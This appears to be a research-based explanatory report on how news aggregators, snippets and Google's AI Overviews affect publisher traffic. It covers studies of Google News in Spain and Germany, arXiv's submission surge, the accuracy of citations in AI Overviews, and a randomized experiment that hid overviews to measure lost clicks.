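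Claussen and colleagues nevertheless estimated the return from automating the whole page by assuming that all clicks would rise by 3.75%. The extra clicks would bring in about $18,270 a month from advertising, while a data scientist would cost $7,200 a month. On these figures, a site would need about 47.5 million clicks a month to break even, and only the 25 largest German news sites had that many. A small site with few regular readers would have less to gain and less data to work with.

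Clicks also don't measure everything editors try to achieve. The algorithm narrowed the range of subjects people read about, and the effect grew as they returned to the site. An editor might put an election story near the top because voters ought to see it, even if a football story would get more clicks. The researchers found that this site's editors mostly favoured popular subjects anyway, so the aims of informing readers and attracting clicks may have differed less there than they would elsewhere.

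### What happened when Facebook removed its editors

Facebook went further than the German site. Its Trending box showed popular news topics. Software found the topics, and a small team of contractors chose among them and wrote short descriptions. In May 2016 former members of the team said that some colleagues had kept out conservative stories, which Facebook denied. That August the company dismissed the contractors and let software produce the box, with other staff checking that each topic was about a real event.

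Within three days the box featured a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and explained that the topic had passed its check because enough articles were about it. Rivera had described this weakness four years earlier. A count of articles or links measures attention and is a poor guide to whether a story is true or current. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018.

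One famous mistake doesn't show that the software made more errors than the editors had. Facebook changed the staff, the descriptions and the checks at the same time, so it's hard to say which change caused the mistake. But the company had removed people who read the articles, and the remaining check could not make up for that.

Other news organisations have automated part of their editors' work while keeping editors involved. According to Nieman Lab, the *New York Times* developed home page algorithms that use editors' judgement at every stage, including in deciding where stories appear. *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation* (Atreja, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) also favours a mixture of people and software.

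### More papers than moderators can check

AI can help editors sort material, but it also lets other people produce far more of it. This has strongly affected arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards and is in the right category. Researchers both write and read the papers, so arXiv has the kind of community the National Research Council thought would maintain a good list.

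Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, or about 1,345 a day. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 per 100. The artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

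Boboris explains that before AI, people could write only so many papers, and moderators could spot anyone who submitted far more. The set of papers was never closed, but the effort of writing them kept it manageable. AI tools have weakened that limit without giving the archive more moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, so other people's work could wait for days or weeks.

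arXiv had already tried several ways to reduce the load. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. From January 2026 new authors needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the evidence moderators look for, such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that a language model has left in the text.

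On 1 October 2026 arXiv temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month while it improved its tools and procedures. Rejected papers count toward the limit, which gives authors a reason to screen out some weak papers themselves. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and Peter Coles, an astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026), expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

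Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the increase slightly, but one month is too short to tell. The cap may also have shared moderators' time more fairly, which was one of its aims, although they had more papers to check than ever.

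## What news aggregators and snippets did to publishers

Publishers are usually glad to appear on Techmeme, but many newspapers spent years fighting Google News, a similar but much larger service launched in 2002. Its software groups reports on the same event and shows a headline, a line or two of text and sometimes a picture, with a link to the publisher's site. Readers learn more from this than from a bare link, but they also get part of the article without visiting the site.

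*Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) reports that in December 2009 Google said it was sending publishers a billion clicks a month from Google News. That total leaves out people who read the headline without clicking, and it includes people who would have visited the newspaper anyway.

### Two opposite effects

Suppose a regional newspaper reports on a chess tournament and names the winner in its headline. The paper loses a visit to substitution when one of its regular readers sees the headline on Google News, learns who won and doesn't visit the site. It gains a visit from discovery, which economists also call market expansion, when someone who has never heard of the paper sees the headline and clicks through to read about the final game. If the paper loses 100 visits to substitution and gains 150 from discovery, it has a net gain of 50 visits.

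A newspaper can count the visitors who arrive from Google News but not the readers who stay away because of it. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where an aggregator suddenly closed or changed what it showed.

### Spain loses Google News

Spain was the clearest case. A new law there required aggregators to pay publishers for links with extracts, and publishers couldn't waive the fee. Google, which ran no advertising on Google News, closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, just before the law took effect.

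*What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) compares visits to Spanish news sites before and after Google News closed in Spain with visits to French sites over the same months. Google News stayed open in France, so the French figures indicate what might have happened in Spain without the closure. The published version puts the fall in daily visits to Spanish sites at between 8% and 14%, which means Google News had been bringing these sites more visits than it took away.

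The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In the 2016 draft, the estimate dropped from between 17% and 20% to 11% when the researchers allowed for different long-term trends in France. Calzada and Gil also adjusted for the fourth week after the closure, when the terrorist attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* caused a surge of visitors to French news sites. Without this adjustment, Spanish sites would have looked worse by comparison than they were.

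The draft also reports that direct visits to newspapers' sites fell by 14%, slightly more than visits from search engines, which fell by 12%. This is puzzling because direct visits should have risen if readers had been using Google News as a substitute. Calzada and Gil suggest that Google News had made people aware of sites they later visited directly. But a similar fall in every kind of visit could also mean that Spanish traffic was declining for some other reason.

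### Articles gained and home pages lost

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) studied the same closure in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, using individual browsing records. They paired each of 2,317 Google News users with someone who hadn't used it but who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the closure, then looked at what each pair had read before it.

Researchers more often match people before an event and compare them afterwards. Here, that would have paired Google News users with non-users, and two people who read the same amount might have had different appetites for news. After the closure, neither group had Google News, so matching people on how much they read then was a better way to find people with similar interests. A gap between the two groups' reading before the closure could then be attributed to Google News.

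While it was open, its users viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites than their partners did. The gain was very uneven.

| Effect of having Google News on page views | All publishers | 20 largest | Smaller publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | +28.8% | +20.1% | +44.6% |
| Home pages and section pages | −8.5% | −13.7% | +4.6% (could be chance) |
| All pages | +9.6% | +2.2% (could be chance) | +26.3% |

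Athey and colleagues treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which understates the larger gains. The 44.6% gain they report for articles at smaller publishers is an increase of about 56%.

Google News linked directly to articles, so readers could skip the home page, where a newspaper's editors had arranged the day's stories. Large newspapers lost home page views and gained about as many article views, but newspapers typically earned more from advertising on their home pages. Suppose a large paper without Google News has 100,000 home page views, worth €10 per thousand, and 68,000 article views, worth €5 per thousand, for a total of €1,340. If Google News changes these views by the percentages in the table, the paper still has 168,000 views but earns about €1,271, or 5% less. A large publisher could therefore reasonably complain about Google News even if its traffic hadn't fallen.

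The closure hurt smaller publishers much more than large ones. VoxEU's *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, a summary of Calzada and Gil's study, reports that lower-ranked sites lost the most visits. By category, sports and regional sites lost the most, national sites lost little, and business sites lost nothing. Advertising revenue also fell, though less on front pages than on the pages where Google News had sent most of its readers.

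The News Media Alliance, the American publishers' trade body, disagreed, arguing in *Google News Shutdown Not Such a Bad Thing in Spain* that the closure had little effect on the publishers it reviewed. The alliance had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted stronger legal protection for publishers, but Athey and colleagues also found little change in total traffic at the 20 largest publishers.

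### What readers couldn't replace

Athey and colleagues also examined which kinds of news people stopped reading. Someone who mostly reads a sports paper can easily find football reports without Google News, but may miss a story about a bank. Before the closure, Google News supplied 44% of its users' page views on subjects that their usual papers covered little, compared with 32% on other subjects. It also helped people find stories within an hour or two of publication.

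After the closure, reading fell by almost 70% for very recent stories on thinly covered subjects, but by less than 20% for older stories on well-covered subjects. This supports the discovery explanation, because reading fell most for the stories that readers' usual newspapers were least able to help them find.

They had also used more newspapers for each subject. The researchers measured this with an index that equals 1 when someone gets all their articles on a subject from one outlet, and 0.5 when they split the articles equally between two. For Catalan independence, the average was 0.80 when people went directly to news sites and 0.53 when they came through Google News. Some of the smaller outlets may have been rewriting other papers' reports, so the extra visits didn't necessarily go to the papers that did the original reporting.

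The data covered only a few months and came only from desktop users of Microsoft products who had agreed to share their browsing. The method also relies on Google News having left no lasting habits. If people kept visiting small sites they had found through it, Google News would still have been increasing their reading after the closure, and the study would understate its effect.

Athey and colleagues describe Calzada and Gil's estimate as almost identical to their own, but their 10% is a difference in pages viewed by Google News users, while Calzada and Gil's 8% to 14% is a fall in visits by all readers. If Google News users had made up a third of the audience and read as much as other people, a 10% fall in their reading would have cut the total by only about 3%. Visits and page views don't move exactly together, but the gap between 3% and 8% to 14% is another reason to trust the direction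 of the Spanish result more than its size.

### When Google removed the Associated Press

An earlier dispute involved full articles rather than extracts. Google had a licence to host articles from the Associated Press, a news agency owned by American newspapers and broadcasters, so people could read them in full without leaving Google. During contract talks, Google stopped adding the agency's stories on 23 December 2009, and they stayed off Google News for about seven weeks. Yahoo News continued to host them.

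Chiou and Tucker compared where people went immediately after visiting Google News and Yahoo News. After the removal, the odds that a Google News user went to a news site next, rather than another kind of site, fell by 28% relative to Yahoo News. Because this is a fall in the odds and not the share, if half of Google News users had gone on to a news site before, about 42% would do so afterward.

So people had apparently used the agency's stories as a starting point. Someone who read its report on Michigan's depressed economy might then go to the *Detroit News* or the *Lansing State Journal* for more detail. The fall was concentrated among local news sites and national ones with a reputation for quality, which could add to a short agency report.

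Total visits to Google News didn't fall noticeably, which suggests that few people had gone there just to skim the agency's articles. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that seven weeks may have been too short for readers to notice the change and switch. They also found that the odds rose by 96% between January 2010 and October, when the stories were fully back. Reversing a 28% fall takes a rise of only 39%, so something else probably changed during those nine months.

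People could read whole articles on Google, but this case doesn't show that a publisher gains when someone else hosts its work in full, because the visits went to newspapers with their own, usually longer, reports. The Associated Press had no popular news site that could lose readers, and it was receiving a licence fee.

### Shorter extracts in Germany

A 2013 German law let publishers charge for longer extracts of their articles. Google asked for permission to use them for free, and a group of more than 200 publishers refused. From 23 October to 5 November 2014, Google kept linking to their articles but shortened the extracts and removed the pictures. The publishers then agreed to free use.

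Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Axel Springer, one of the largest of these publishers, said that its traffic had fallen by nearly 40%, and its traffic from Google News by almost 80%. The published study by Calzada and Gil found that total visits to Springer's sites fell by 8%, with no significant change across all the publishers that had refused. In their draft, Springer's visits from search engines fell by only about 10%. Döpfner was using the episode to demonstrate Google's power over publishers, which may have encouraged him to emphasise the worst figures.

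Springer may have lost readers to competitors whose links still had longer extracts and pictures, because someone choosing between two reports on the same event may pick the fuller entry. Calzada and Gil couldn't separate this effect from a general loss of interest in articles with short extracts.

A different German study complicates the Spanish finding about small publishers. In August 2014, three other aggregators, GMX, Web.de and T-Online, dropped the same group's articles entirely. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) compared audited monthly visits to 57 local news sites in the group and 83 outside it. On average, removal made no difference. But larger sites tended to lose visits and smaller ones to gain them, and a site twice the size of another did about 6% worse.

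Meyer and colleagues argue that readers who see many outlets side by side choose names they recognise, so a small paper's readers tend to move to larger ones. In Spain, Google News disappeared for every outlet at once, whereas these German sites left aggregators that still listed their competitors. The German sites were also all local, so a "large" one was not comparable to an outlet in Spain's top 20. The study compares periods 17 months apart, so other changes could have affected the results. Still, it is good evidence that not every small publisher gains from being listed.

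### Testing the length of an extract

*Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments* (Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments on Newscron, a Swiss news app. In the iPhone version, a reader chose a story from a list and then saw a headline, an extract and usually a picture. A button led to the full article on the newspaper's site. For two weeks in spring 2012, the app randomly varied the length of the extract.

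The results below are for stories with only one article, so readers weren't choosing between newspapers.

| Length of extract in characters | Share of views that led to the full article |
|---|---|
| 98 | 71.7% |
| 147 | 66.5% |
| 196 | 62.1% |
| 245 (average on Google News) | 59.0% |
| 294 | 55.4% |
| 343 | 54.9% |

The longest extract drew almost a quarter fewer clicks than the shortest, though the difference between the two longest could be due to chance. Dellarocas and colleagues had expected clicks to rise at first, as longer extracts told readers what an article was about, and to fall only when the extracts gave too much away. They found only a decline, probably because the headline and the shortest extract, at 98 characters, had already told readers enough to decide whether to click.

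Readers clicked more often on technology, entertainment and sport than on local, international or business news. The researchers suggest that people often want to know that a distant event has happened but don't want the details, so an extract can be enough for them.

However, when several newspapers covered the same story, readers were more likely to choose the article with the longer extract. Each paper could therefore gain clicks by showing more than its competitors, but if every paper did so, they might all lose clicks. This would help explain how shorter extracts could hurt Springer even though longer ones reduce clicks overall.

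The experiment is strong evidence on substitution because each reader saw a randomly assigned extract. It can't measure discovery, since everyone was already using the app. The click rates are also unusually high, because readers had chosen the story before they saw the extract.

### When the extract is the whole answer

Readers of Google News in Spain and Germany, and of Newscron, generally had to click through to read an article. The discovery effect in Spain depended on that click, which took readers to newspapers they hadn't known. The Spanish gains therefore may not carry over to services that give a full answer, such as AI Overviews, which Agarwal and Sen (2026) call "a more intensive form of content synthesis" in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*.

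The length of an extract is only a rough guide to how much it reveals. "You may not castle while your king is in check" is less than half as long as Newscron's shortest extract, yet it fully answers the chess learner's question from 1997. A 343-character extract from a report on a chess final might leave out most of the game. Google's featured snippets, passages from a single page shown above the ordinary results, often answer short factual questions like the learner's. None of these experiments tested featured snippets, and news readers may behave differently from people looking up a rule.

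The Associated Press case suggests that people sometimes want more even after reading a complete article. Readers went on to newspapers that could tell them more about their own town or explain the story in more depth. A chess club might likewise attract visitors with practice problems or an explanation of why the rule exists, but probably not with the rule alone.

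## How AI summaries choose and use sources

Readers of a featured snippet can see whose words they are reading, but an AI Overview draws on several pages, which makes it harder to tell where each sentence came from.

Suppose the chess learner now asks Google, "Can I castle if my king was in check earlier in the game?" The answer is yes, if the king got out of check without moving and the other conditions for castling hold.

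### From question to overview

According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google shows an overview only when its systems determine that it would add something to the ordinary results, so overviews often don't appear. Google doesn't publish its exact criteria. In May 2024, after problems with some early overviews, Google said it aimed not to show them for hard news and had tightened the rules for health topics, 9to5Google reported.

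The next step is an ordinary search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes a description of it from Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Google's systems check that the ranked results are relevant to the query and give the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the chess learner, it might search for "castling rules" and "when do you lose the right to castle".

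In a podcast transcribed by Search Engine Journal, the Google engineer Nikola Todorovic said that an AI overview combines a selection of the search results, using their titles, their snippets and some further context from the pages. Todorovic described the underlying retrieval and ranking as "the old school".

Finally, according to Google, the model writes the answer from the search results and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information". A link therefore leads to a page that should agree with the sentence, but the sentence may have come from a different page. For example, thousands of pages explain castling, so a chess club's explanation could shape the answer while the link goes to another site. This is an inference from Google's wording, and outsiders can't check it because they see only the query and the finished page.

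Google also considers layout and variety when choosing which links to display. Readers have some influence too. In May 2026 Google began marking links in its AI answers that lead to sites the reader had already chosen as favourites, according to its *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

A language model can also answer without searching. It doesn't need to look up the capital of France, for example, because it learned this in training. Engineers call knowledge stored this way parametric memory. An answer drawn from it has no source page and may be out of date if the facts have changed since training.

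AI Mode usually searches as well, running its own fan-out queries and linking to pages, but it is built for conversation, so the learner could follow up with "What if the rook was attacked?" Google says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques and therefore show different links. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, cites data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb showing that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026. The two features are becoming less distinct. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, describes overviews that open into something like AI Mode and push the ordinary results further down.

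Chatbots such as ChatGPT can answer from memory or search the web, and two chatbots may choose quite different sources for the same question. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google Search, three times each. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the websites they displayed, and in 77% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 2% for Google's AI Overviews. Results for one service may therefore not apply to another.

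### Which older jobs an overview does

When someone asks about castling, Google's software does an editor's job by choosing a few pages from thousands. It chooses single pages after each question, whereas directory editors chose whole sites in advance. The cards beside an overview show a site's name and an article's title, so they partly serve as directory entries.

An Open Directory description only described what readers would find on a site, whereas the overview gives the learner the rule itself, including the exceptions, as the chess club's page does, so the software is doing a publisher's work using what publishers have written.

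How much an AI overview describes sources, and how much it explains the subject itself, depends on the question. If a learner asks for good chess sites for beginners, the overview has to describe sites, much as an editor would. If the learner asks about last night's final, the model can explain the result only after somebody has reported it. A model can take over much of the explaining, but people still have to attend the matches and test the chess sets.

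### How often overviews appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an overview range from 14% to 96% of searches, mainly because researchers used very different searches.

| Study | Searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches in the US | 13.7% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 351 searches for products in the Netherlands | 38.2% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Participants' own searches in the US | About 42% |
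| Xu and colleagues, questions only | 4,198 trending questions | 64.7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | 96.4% |

The lowest figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the most detailed audit of overviews so far. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran the searches that Google listed as trending each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, using a fresh browser in Virginia. More than half were about sport. Two-word searches made up 41% of the total and brought up an overview 3.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for searches of six or more words.

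How often overviews appeared also varied with the wording of the question. They appeared for 84.3% of questions beginning with "how", 47.9% of those beginning with "who", and 34 of the 35 beginning with "can", so the chess learner would probably see one. The rate also varied by subject, from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure to 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics.

Agarwal and Sen recorded what people actually searched for in January and February 2026, and overviews appeared for 42% of those searches. At the rates Xu and colleagues found, including 9.5% for searches that weren't questions, about 59% of the searches by Agarwal and Sen's participants would have had to be questions to reach 42%. That seems too high for ordinary use, so the mix of subjects probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The 42% is the best guide to everyday searching, though it covers only people using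 Chrome on a desktop computer.

The health questions came from a set written to test chatbots. Half of them had more than 31 words, and nearly all were requests for the kind of explanation that overviews are meant to give. The 38.2% for products may be too low, because it counts only overviews whose text the researchers' software could recover.

### Which pages overviews cite

The overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit contained 61,212 links, typically eight each. On average, 31.5% of the websites an overview cited were among the first five ordinary results, and 70.2% were somewhere on the first page.

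Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews differently from ordinary results. Fan-out may explain much of the difference. If the model also searches for "when do you lose the right to castle", it may find a page that ranks first for those words but doesn't rank for the learner's own question. Google could then be using the same ranking method on different searches. Either way, the chess club's page might rank first in the ordinary results and get no link in the overview, or get a link without ranking for the question.

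The audit also compared the sources' credibility, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

| Ordinary results in the comparison | Average score of pages cited in overviews | Average score of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
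| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Overviews cite much more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole, but the first page sets a low standard. It had an average of 32 links, and half of them went to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Someone who used to click the first or second result already got sources at least as credible as the ones overviews cite. The credibility scores also leave out about 40% of the cited pages and half of the ordinary results, because the ratings don't cover those sites.

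AI overviews spread their links more widely than the first pages of search results did. The five most-cited sites received 20% of the links in overviews, compared with 47% for the five most common sites on the first pages. YouTube, which Google owns, was the most cited site in overviews, with 5.5% of the links.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached the opposite conclusion on both points. They ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search showed fewer little-known sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search. The two studies measured credibility differently, but that doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Aral and colleagues used, overviews still scored higher than the full first page. The choice of queries and changes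 to Google's system between 2024 and 2026 could also account for the difference.

A third comparison, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 14,212 queries and found that generative search moved attention away from popular and institutional sites and towards Google's own. Generative search results also changed more than ordinary results did, both between runs of the same query and after small edits to it.

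### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Xu and colleagues used a language model to break the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
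| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The claims in the last three rows, 11.0% of the total, lacked proper support. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would only loop around it. In 42% of overviews, every claim had support.

The 11% probably overstates Google's errors. The researchers couldn't read most social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as errors when the cited page had changed before the crawler reached it. But the test could also miss errors, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the researchers didn't check whether the page itself was right.

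The health study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), produced a much worse result. In September 2026, it checked statements in overviews against their cited pages and estimated that the pages supported only 56.7% of the statements, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice.

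In Xu and colleagues' audit, by contrast, health was the best category, with sources supporting 94.8% of claims. That figure comes from only 74 overviews, and trending searches are usually much simpler than the long medical questions in Agnoli and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues also checked one small fact at a time, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked whole statements, which can fail because of one unsupported detail. Agnoli and colleagues also used a stricter program. It disagreed with human checkers on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases the people thought the page did support the statement. The 56.7% figure is adjusted for this, but the adjustment is uncertain.

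The two studies agree more closely on which pages overviews use. In the health study, 44.4% of the top five ordinary results were also cited in the overview. About 27% of the pages cited in overviews were in the top five, close to the 31.5% of websites in Xu and colleagues' audit. Overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more government services and academic hospitals. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six quality measures.

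### Sources or memory?

Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers against checklists that physicians had written. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, mostly losing points for what they left out. They did well in emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency in 94.9% of cases. But where physicians had named false or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made one. The checklists suit a chatbot's longer answers, which probably lowered the overviews' completeness scores.

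Overviews were no more accurate when their citations supported them better. The roughly 9% of overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 39.2% for the rest. If most of the information had come from the retrieved pages, better-supported answers would probably have scored higher.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The pages may also be outdated or contradictory. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because that would require comparing the same model's answers with and without search.

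An earlier test points in a similar direction. Oumi, which made the checking program that Agnoli and colleagues used, tested overviews on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. The overviews were right about nine times in ten, according to The Decoder, but the program found support in the cited pages for only 67% of statements. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble real searches, and that one AI system was grading another.

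The objection about real searches is fair, and it also applies to the health questions. All three tests also used AI to check AI, though Xu and colleagues' checker agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 claims. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that Google has since changed the system. In November 2026 it began using a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for the hardest overview questions, so these error rates may already be out of date.

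### How sites try to be cited

Site owners once filled metatags with popular words and built link farms to rise in search results. Many now try to get AI services to cite them, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation or answer engine optimisation. Some add a file called llms.txt to guide language models around their site, or split their articles into short pieces that a model can extract. Others write a separate page for every fan-out query they can think of, or arrange for people to mention their brand on forums and blogs.

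Google advises site owners to ignore most of these tactics. It says that Search doesn't use llms.txt files and that its systems can find the relevant part of a long page. Its spam rules prohibit creating pages for many variations of a query mainly to manipulate the results. Google is less definite about fake mentions, which it says aren't "as helpful as it might seem". They may still work sometimes, and Google has good reason to discourage them even if they do. Its advice also covers only its own search, so a tactic that fails there might still work on another company's chatbot.

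These tactics closely resemble older ones. An llms.txt file, like a metatag, lets owners describe their own pages to a machine. A fake mention imitates an independent recommendation, as a link farm does. Ordinary search work still matters because an AI overview can cite a page only if it is in Google's index, is eligible to appear with a snippet, and belongs to a site whose owner has left it available for Google's AI features.

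Google recommends "non-commodity" content, which offers something readers can't get from common knowledge. Its example of commodity content is a list of tips for first-time home buyers, which it contrasts with one buyer's account of skipping the inspection. By this standard, the chess club should write about its own games instead of explaining castling again. But many people still need the rule explained, and an AI overview can get an explanation from any of thousands of pages.

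Owners also find it harder to tell whether their efforts are working. In 2003 the club could search Google for "castle out of check" and see where its page ranked. An overview may cite different pages the next time someone asks, so the club learns little from one check. Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, used to combine clicks from AI answers with all other search clicks. It now lists clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode separately (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*), so the club can find out whether a citation brings it any visitors.

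## How much AI summaries reduce clicks

Google's new report shows the chess club how many people clicked through from an AI Overview, but not how many would have visited if Google had shown only links. Newspapers had the same problem with Google News, and researchers had to wait until the service closed or changed somewhere to measure its effect. The evidence on AI Overviews is better because two researchers hid them from randomly chosen people.

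### An experiment with hidden overviews

Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension that recorded people's Google searches, the results they saw and the links they clicked. They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The researchers followed each participant for two weeks in January and February 2026.

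Software assigned the participants to groups at random. For 396 people, Google looked the same as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said they hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure whether they had.

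Agarwal and Sen (2026) listed clicks as a main outcome in the plan they registered beforehand, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, so they couldn't pick a more striking measure afterwards. In the draft they published in April 2026, they estimated a 38% fall in organic clicks, based on 70,132 searches in the two main groups, and in June they revised the estimate to 39.8%, based on 68,089 searches.

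| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, where Google would show an overview (June) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, where Google would show an overview (June) | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search, where Google would show an overview (April) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Organic clicks per search, all other searches (April) | 0.63 | 0.66 (could be chance) |

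For every 1,000 searches with an overview, people made about 370 clicks to outside websites instead of 620. The 370 includes clicks on the overview's own links, which made up only about 8% of all clicks in the study, Agarwal and Sen later wrote in the online magazine ProMarket. The last row of the table is a check on the method, because it covers pages the extension didn't change. The two groups should have clicked about equally often on those pages, and they did.

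After two weeks, when about 60% of participants still had the extension, the researchers swapped the two groups. Participants who now saw overviews clicked less than before, and those who no longer saw them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. This makes it unlikely that one group was simply more inclined to click.

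### What stayed the same

Hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to clicks on advertisements. These clicks were rare, so the experiment could have missed a small change.

People were also equally satisfied with or without overviews, rating Google about 4 out of 5 both overall and for the quality of its information. In a podcast interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal acknowledged that people might not remember a small convenience when asked two weeks later. But the survey could detect a large change, because people in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings.

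The third null result, on how often people searched, is less certain. In the April draft, people who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about five fewer. The margin of error runs from 22 fewer to 12 more, so overviews might lead people to search noticeably more often, which could make up for fewer clicks per search.

Counting each person's total clicks avoids this problem, since the total includes clicks from any extra searching. On searches that would bring up an overview, people made 16 clicks in two weeks when they saw the overviews and 23.5 when they didn't. Any extra searches were too few to make up for the lost clicks, at least over two weeks.

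### Which clicks disappeared

Google put more than 87% of the overviews at the top of the page, and nearly all of the effect came from these. In the April draft, people made 0.60 clicks per search when the extension hid an overview at the top and 0.32 when it was shown, a fall of 47%. When the overview was further down, they made 0.69 clicks with it hidden and 0.68 with it shown.

This doesn't prove that moving every overview down would bring the clicks back, because Google chose the positions and may have put overviews lower for searches where people wanted a website anyway. People clicked more often on those searches even when the overviews were hidden.

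The highest-ranked pages lost the most clicks. The first organic result, which was the most valuable position for a publisher in ordinary search results, got 0.23 clicks per search without an overview and 0.12 with one at the top. If the chess club's page on castling ranked first for 1,000 typical searches of this kind, an overview would cut its visits from about 230 to 120.

The losses also depended on why people were searching. Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches (to learn something), 15% of navigational searches (to reach a particular site), and 6% of transactional searches (such as shopping). Because informational searches also made up 71% of the total, they accounted for about 92% of all overviews. Hiding overviews on these searches added 0.26 clicks per search.

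Agarwal and Sen found no measurable effect on the other two kinds, but they had little data on them. By these percentages, fewer than 500 transactional searches triggered an overview. A shop may therefore lose fewer clicks than a site that explains the rules of chess, but the experiment can't rule out a loss.

### Why the AI Mode results are only exploratory

People sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.53 for the group that used Google as usual. Both figures are averages over all searches, because AI Mode has no separate category of searches without a summary. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so clicks per question were even lower.

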